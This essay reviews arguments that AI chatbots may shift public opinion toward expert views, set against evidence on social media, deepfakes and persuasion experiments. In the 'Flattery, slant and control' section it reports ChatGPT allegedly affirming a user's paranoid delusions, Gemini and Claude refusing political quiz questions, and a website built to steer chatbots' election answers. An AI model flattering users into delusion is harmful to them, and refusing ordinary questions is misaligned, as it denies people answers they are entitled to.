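Some readers went further than Williams. A commenter at Persuasion called highbrow misinformation "1000000 times worse" than the populist kind, arguing that whoever controls the information institutions put out controls the public. Williams thinks the populist right is much worse, because its leading figures tell bigger lies more brazenly and have built nothing comparable to a university or a serious newspaper. He points out that people inside established institutions brought nearly all his examples to light. When Musk took up the exploitation scandal, most of his real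 evidence came from official reports and professional journalists. Another Persuasion reader remembered learning about the gangs from The Wall Street Journal, years before Musk mentioned them.

Williams's point is a good one, but he could only list errors that somebody had already exposed. His examples would therefore show insiders correcting mistakes even if institutions never corrected most of their mistakes. Correction can also be slow; Casey's findings came five years after the Home Office report.

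### Did social media break American politics?

In July 2025 Williams challenged a related belief, that social media is to blame for much of what has gone wrong in the United States. *The Case Against Social Media is Weaker Than You Think* opens with some of the people who hold it, including Barack Obama and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Williams also disputed Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that the warnings about social media had turned out to be accurate, after Yudkowsky had asked whether anyone wanted to.

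He developed the argument in an article for Asterisk. Polarisation in the United States began to rise decades before Facebook, as the two parties split over civil rights. Partisan talk radio spread after 1987, when the government stopped requiring broadcasters to treat controversial subjects fairly, and cable news followed. Between 1996 and 2016, polarisation grew most among older Americans, who used social media least. Levi Boxell, who led that research, later compared hostility between parties in twelve wealthy countries over forty years. It rose most in the United States but fell in six of the twelve, including during the years when social media use spread. Joe Uscinski and colleagues found no increase in conspiracy theorising over time in four separate analyses.

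Nathan Witkin replied in the magazine Arachne in September 2025 with *The Case Against Social Media Is Stronger Than You Think*. He thinks the case "has, if anything, been understated" on both epistemic and political grounds. The dispute depends heavily on how to interpret a set of experiments that Meta and outside academics ran around the 2020 election.

In one of these, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and had some of them deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the vote. The effects on polarisation, turnout and belief in the election's legitimacy were close to zero. Other teams replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, removed reshared posts, or reduced what users saw from like-minded sources. People's feeds changed a good deal, but the researchers detected no meaningful change in their political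 attitudes.

These results are strong evidence about individuals but weaker evidence about society, because somebody who leaves Facebook for six weeks still lives in a country where other people use it. Politicians still write for it, journalists find stories there, and friends repeat what they have read. Boxell's finding about older Americans has the same weakness, since older people who never go online may watch a news channel that takes its stories from Twitter. Williams accepts that nobody can test the effect of removing the platforms from a whole society. He also notes that the experiments were short and covered only two platforms, on which Meta had already tightened moderation.

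Later experiments on X (formerly Twitter) did find effects. In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly gave about 5,000 American users either an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on some issues, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Trump. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, apparently because users kept following the conservative activists it had introduced them to. This may explain why the Meta teams, who had only tested removing the algorithm, found so little. Williams had argued in Asterisk that the platforms can't explain why problems are concentrated on the right, because they run the same algorithm for everyone. The study weakens this argument, one of several he made there, because X's single algorithm promoted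 conservative content.

However, the researchers found no effect on party loyalty or on hostility towards the other party, which still fits Williams's view that people's core commitments are hard to move. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues did change hostility, in an experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 campaign. When they reduced the number of aggressively partisan posts, users' feelings towards the other party warmed by about two points on a hundred-point scale. This effect was small, but it came from changing a single website for only ten days.

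Williams thinks social media matters. In *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy* (2025), he argues that it removed media gatekeepers, which revealed populist views that were already widespread and made them seem normal. According to *Beware the Funhouse Mirror* (Lloyd, 2026), the psychologist Jay Van Bavel compares the platforms to a funhouse mirror that distorts public opinion. Van Bavel has a point about who posts, since the Pew Research Center found in 2019 that a tenth of American adults on Twitter wrote 97% of the tweets about national politics. Many people may share the populist views that Williams describes, but a politician who judges the public by its posts mostly reads those of a small and unusually committed minority.

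The platforms have also changed since Meta ran its experiments. Yglesias, whose views on elite misinformation Williams admires, is much more worried than Williams about short videos. *Sometimes Things Get Worse* quotes him as saying that most of what people now watch on TikTok, YouTube and Meta's services "is not social at all". Companies choose the videos by predicting what will keep each viewer watching, so friends have little influence on what people see. The 2020 experiments can't show much about the effects of this change, because Instagram had launched its short-video service only that August.

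## The argument that chatbots favour expert opinion, and the replies

Before Williams argued that AI might improve public debate, he thought people were exaggerating the damage it would do. In January 2026 he and Shevlin discussed the usual fears with Sacha Altay, a co-author of *Misinformation on Misinformation*, who listed three: that AI will produce more misinformation, make it more convincing, and tailor it to each person. On quantity, Altay said that a shop doesn't sell more umbrellas just by stocking more, since demand depends on the rain. On quality, he said that people have been able to fake photographs since photography began, and have coped by judging the source. If a stranger posted a video of President Macron announcing a war, most viewers would wait for the main news outlets to confirm it. Tailoring seems to add little, because in experiments facts and good arguments change more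 minds than messages matched to people's politics.

Neither host was entirely reassured. Shevlin brought up Amelia, an anti-immigration character in a British game meant to prevent radicalisation. Opponents of immigration made huge numbers of AI images of her, and he thought the joke would have died much sooner without AI. Williams worried that a tool that argues well on request might help Holocaust deniers more than historians, because historians already have excellent evidence and arguments, while deniers have few capable people on their side.

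Narayanan and Kapoor had taken a similar view of the 2024 elections. For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (December 2024), they reviewed the cases in a database compiled by *Wired* magazine. In half of them, nobody was trying to deceive voters. Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI newsreaders to protect themselves from the government. In the deceptive cases, someone could have made a similar fake cheaply without AI.

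That review is now out of date, because the tools have improved and campaigns use them far more. *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026) cites a New York Times report that campaigns in the American midterms had spent at least $137 million on AI-generated adverts by mid-October. Nieman Lab put the figure at $187 million in November. Yet Kotran, who had once predicted a cascade of crises from deepfakes, also quotes Harvard's Ash Center, which in late October knew of "no standout stories of deepfakes significantly misleading a particular segment of voters". Many small deceptions could have escaped notice, but the disaster that people predicted in 2024 didn't happen in 2026 either.

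### Why chatbots might spread expert opinion

Williams made a more hopeful claim in "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion", published on 3 March 2026. The essay develops his contrast between social media, which he sees as democratising, and LLMs, which he sees as technocratising because their answers lean heavily towards expert opinion. He therefore expects people who ask LLMs about facts to move closer to the experts and to one another.

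The second part of this argument comes from the journalist Dylan Matthews, according to Hvylya's *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage*. In *Pro-social media*, Matthews divides communication technologies into those that make people's pictures of reality diverge and those that make them converge. The printing press made them diverge by spreading Protestant ideas and letting scholars compare contradictory texts. American network television made them converge. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time were showing one of three newscasts, all of which relied heavily on official sources. Matthews thinks LLMs resemble network television because they behave much the same way for everyone until a user gives them context. His essay in turn quotes an earlier remark by Williams that LLMs "technocratise" information.

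Williams also returns to Lippmann's intelligence bureaus. According to Hvylya's *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus*, he thinks Western countries partly followed Lippmann's plan after the Second World War, when they expanded their civil services and science agencies, while journalism became more professional. Social media then weakened these institutions' influence on public opinion. Chatbots may now restore some of that influence, although the companies that make them pursue profit rather than Lippmann's ideal.

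Williams gives two reasons why people who ignore scientists might listen to a chatbot. The first is that it can answer their particular questions. A parent who has heard that vaccines cause autism can ask what kinds of evidence exist, raise a doubt about one study, and keep asking without tiring anyone. The second concerns status. Experts are sometimes rude or condescending, and admitting a mistake to them in public is embarrassing. A conversation with a chatbot is usually private, and the chatbot isn't a social rival.

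Williams concedes that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong", and that chatbots might reduce the diversity of opinion. His own examples of highbrow misinformation show how serious this could be. If someone had asked a chatbot in 2021 about the ethnicity of child exploitation gangs, it would probably have cited the flawed Home Office report. A mistake like that is harder to correct if millions of people hear it from what seems to be a neutral source. Mihm (2026), in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, warns of "a new kind of groupthink". Network television had the same fault. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on buses in the South, though Smith could have said the same things without trouble a few years later.

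The claim is also more modest than the essay's title. Hvylya's *Anti-social media* notes that Williams expects chatbots to make a difference "at the margin" and thinks immigration policy matters more.

### A disputed question put to Grok

Matthews's main example is the killing of Renee Good. On 7 January 2026 Jonathan Ross, an agent of the US immigration service ICE, shot her as she drove her car in Minneapolis. Elon Musk wrote on X that she had "tried to run people over". Someone then asked Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company, whether the video supported his claim, and Grok answered that it didn't. Matthews reports that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini gave similar answers, with perhaps a few more caveats. He thinks the answers were similar because developers train their models in much the same way on much the same text.

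This is impressive as a test of independence from an owner, but it's weaker as a test of accuracy, because models that learned from the same sources can share the same mistakes. ICE later released its own video, which provided a separate check, and Matthews thinks it confirmed that Good was steering away.

Another user asked whether Ross was justified in using lethal force, and Grok again answered no. This question is only partly factual, because two people can agree about where the car was going and still disagree about how much danger an officer must be in before shooting. Williams's argument is most convincing for questions that evidence can settle, such as which way the car was going. When a chatbot answers the legal and moral question in the same confident tone, it may be passing on the values of educated professionals along with their knowledge.

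### Who took it up

Several writers credit Williams. Eric Levitz, in *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (Vox, 2026), credits both him and Matthews but puts much more weight on financial incentives. He argues that a social media company profits as much from a popular lie as from a popular truth, whereas an AI company wants to sell its models to law firms and banks, which won't pay for false summaries of case law. He doubts that a company could easily make a model that is careful at work but careless about politics.

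The political commentator Richard Hanania also credits Williams and is more enthusiastic. Hanania (2026) argues that people who get good advice from a chatbot about their diet or their car will come to trust it about politics too. He doesn't expect conservatives to switch to partisan chatbots, and recalls the "Freedom Phone", a rebranded Chinese phone that conservative influencers promoted in 2021 for $500, though it normally cost $119.

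Both writers cite a preprint by the economist Thomas Renault and colleagues, who analysed 1,671,841 requests for fact-checks that X users sent to Grok or to another chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. The two chatbots usually agreed and rarely disagreed strongly. When the researchers used Grok through its developer interface, it agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. On X, the chatbots rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often than Democrats'.

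Hanania finds it hopeful that Republican-leaning accounts made more of the requests. But a person who tags Grok under an opponent's post may want to win an argument and may ignore an unwelcome answer. Users also chose which posts to check, so the results can't show how accurate each party's posts are overall.

Narayanan has reached a related conclusion, with no known influence from Williams. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Chatbots*, Narayanan told a journalism conference that chatbots could become a default source of factual answers within a decade. His reason is that companies are making the answers more reliable by combining language models with tools that search the web, retrieve documents and analyse data. He doesn't consider this future inevitable.

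### The Financial Times simulation

The best-known version of the argument is John Burn-Murdoch's Financial Times article of 28 March 2026, "Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite". It drew on data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans. *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, traced the word "technocratising" to Williams's essay of 3 March. This links the two pieces but doesn't prove that Burn-Murdoch got the idea from Williams.

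James Rosen-Birch described and attacked Burn-Murdoch's method in UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch had LLMs play the part of users, gave half of them opinions taken from survey data, and had them discuss politics with the main chatbots. He then calculated each user's new opinion as 80% of the old one plus 20% of the chatbot's. He classed ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek as centre-left and Grok as centre-right, and concluded that chatbots nudge people towards moderate and expert views.

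The result depends largely on the weighting. Suppose opinions run from 0 to 10, and a chatbot gives everyone an answer of 5. A user at 10 moves to 9 (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5) and a user at 0 moves to 1, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 to 8. It would shrink by a fifth whatever answer the chatbot gave, as long as everyone got the same one, so the size of the change is assumed rather than found.

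Now suppose the chatbot flatters its users by answering 8 to the first and 2 to the second. They end up at 9.6 and 0.4, and the gap shrinks only to 9.2. If it repeated each user's opinion, the gap wouldn't shrink at all. The result therefore depends on how far chatbots adjust their answers to please people, a factor Rosen-Birch says Burn-Murdoch ignored. Simulated users are a poor way to measure this, since LLMs tend to be agreeable whichever role they are given.

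Burn-Murdoch took the 20% figure from research on persuasion published in *Science*. But the researchers tested chatbots that had been instructed to persuade people, and most people's chatbots have not been.

From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026) makes a more political complaint. Its author suspects that the story appeals to journalists and commentators because social media has hurt them in particular, and says that Burn-Murdoch offers no evidence that social media is populist. That seems too strong, since Language Log says Burn-Murdoch's article does present some. The point about self-interest is fair, and it also applies to a philosopher who defends expertise, but it doesn't make Burn-Murdoch or the philosopher wrong.

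### Flattery, slant and control

In the worst cases of flattery, known as "AI psychosis", a chatbot encourages someone's delusions. Levitz describes Stein-Erik Soelberg, who shared paranoid beliefs with ChatGPT for months. It eventually began to affirm them, and allegedly nudged him towards killing his mother. Such cases are rare, but milder flattery is common in long conversations. Matthews says this gives him the most doubt about his own theory. He guesses that serious cases involve a minority of users who have given the chatbot a lot of context, but admits he doesn't know.

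Companies could make the problem worse on purpose. In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, Brady and Finkel reply to the Financial Times that a company whose free product is funded by advertisers makes its money by capturing attention. Levitz's argument about law firms and banks is weakest on this point, because a company that is losing the business market might try to keep ordinary users by telling them what they want to hear.

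Political slant is a separate problem, because chatbots could give every user the same answer and still be slanted. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes tests of seven chatbots, two of them openly political, on quizzes that place people on a partisan scale. Apart from Grok, the chatbots hadn't changed much as politics in Washington changed. Gemini and Claude repeatedly refused to answer questions on two of the quizzes. The Brookings researchers think developers can't remove bias entirely.

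Williams's argument would lead us to expect some left-wing slant in chatbots, because experts in many fields lean left and chatbots learn from what they write. The risk is that conservatives will notice and stop listening to chatbots. One reader of Language Log complained that chatbots are "quite distinctly not on the side of climate scepticism" and called this censorship, though Williams would call it technocratising.

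Another reader pointed out that corporations own the largest models and could censor them. Musk's company has tried to change its chatbot's politics. In July 2025 an update led Grok to call itself "MechaHitler", and the company soon reversed the update. Hanania and Levitz conclude that it's hard to bias a model without making it worse, but one clumsy attempt doesn't show that a subtler one would fail.

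People who don't own a model can also influence chatbots' answers. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) discusses the Ballot Brief, a website that Ben Torres Ezrick built with AI to influence what chatbots tell people about elections. In tests by The Washington Post, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the midterms, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. Claude at first relied on voter guides from established nonprofits, but in the second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief too.

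This is a serious problem for Williams's argument. A chatbot's training may favour experts, but on a new or local question it has to search the web, where there may be little expert writing. The search tools that Narayanan expects to make chatbots more reliable can also lead them to a site like this one.

### How much do chatbots change people's minds?

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published the most encouraging experiment for Williams in *Science* in 2024. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, then had GPT-4 Turbo argue with them for three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Belief changed far less in a control group that chatted with the model about something else.

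Chatbots can also change political opinions, as two larger projects showed in December 2025:

| Researchers | Design | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues, in *Science* | 76,977 people in Britain, 19 models, 707 political issues | Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing its instructions by up to 27%; personalising messages added little |
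| Hause Lin and colleagues, in *Nature* | Conversations about candidates with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland | A pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5; effects in Canada and Poland were around 10 points |

Both projects also give reasons for caution. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that the most persuasive arguments in the British experiments tended to be the least accurate. Dense, factual arguments work well, but a model instructed to persuade also produces more false claims. *AI chatbots can persuade voters to change their minds* (2025), a commentary in *Nature*, adds that chatbots' factual claims were less accurate when they supported right-wing positions. Propagandists could therefore also use the skill that lets a chatbot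 correct a conspiracy theory.

It also isn't clear that chatbots persuade better than people. In one experiment on the war in Ukraine and immigration policy, conversations with AI reduced polarisation by roughly 10 percentage points, but so did people with a financial incentive to persuade and a fixed text. This counts against the idea that a chatbot's patience and politeness make it especially convincing. Its advantage may simply be that it's always available, whereas few scientists have time to argue with strangers.

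Outside the laboratory, people have to choose to ask a chatbot about politics. In Britain, about 13% of eligible voters used one to look for political information in the week before the 2024 election. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep seeing little political news, and that AI will mostly reinforce their existing habits. Altay made a similar point to Williams, that people rarely adopt their partner's politics, and he didn't see how ChatGPT could be more persuasive than a partner.

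These reasons not to panic about AI propaganda are equally good reasons to doubt that chatbots will repair public debate, so Williams can't easily accept them only when discussing propaganda. He could reply that people go to a chatbot because they want an answer, while propaganda has to find an audience. This does give accurate chatbots some advantage.

### Which experts would gain?

In *Power to the laypeople!* (2026), the economist Lionel Page argues that AI will reduce experts' "intellectual market power", the influence they have because their audience can't easily check what they say. This seems at first to be the opposite of what Williams predicts. Page's example is Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19. Raoult's first study didn't assign the treatment at random, and its final analysis left out several treated patients who did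 badly. A second study had 80 patients and no control group. Few members of the public could have spotted these faults in 2020, but anyone can now ask a chatbot whether the drug works.

The two arguments are compatible. A chatbot can contradict Raoult only because other scientists ran better trials, so he loses influence while the scientific consensus gains it. Experts who rely on their titles stand to lose more influence than those with good evidence. Chatbots are less able to correct experts when most of a profession is wrong, because they then have little good criticism to draw on.

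Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi focus less on whether chatbots are accurate than on what kind of thing they are. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology*, they criticise people who treat AGI as a "Philosopher's Stone" that will dissolve human institutions. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, their 2025 article with Alison Gopnik and James Evans, compares LLMs to markets, democracies and bureaucracies. All of these turn what huge numbers of people know or want into a simpler summary, such as a price, an election result or a figure for gross domestic product. These summaries are useful but leave a lot out, and they can change how people behave.

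Neither Page nor Farrell and Shalizi are known to have been replying to Williams, but the comparison with GDP makes his worry about diversity more concrete. GDP leaves out unpaid housework, so governments that judge themselves by it have less reason to notice who does that work. A chatbot's summary of expert opinion could similarly leave out a minority of scientists, including some who later turn out to be right.
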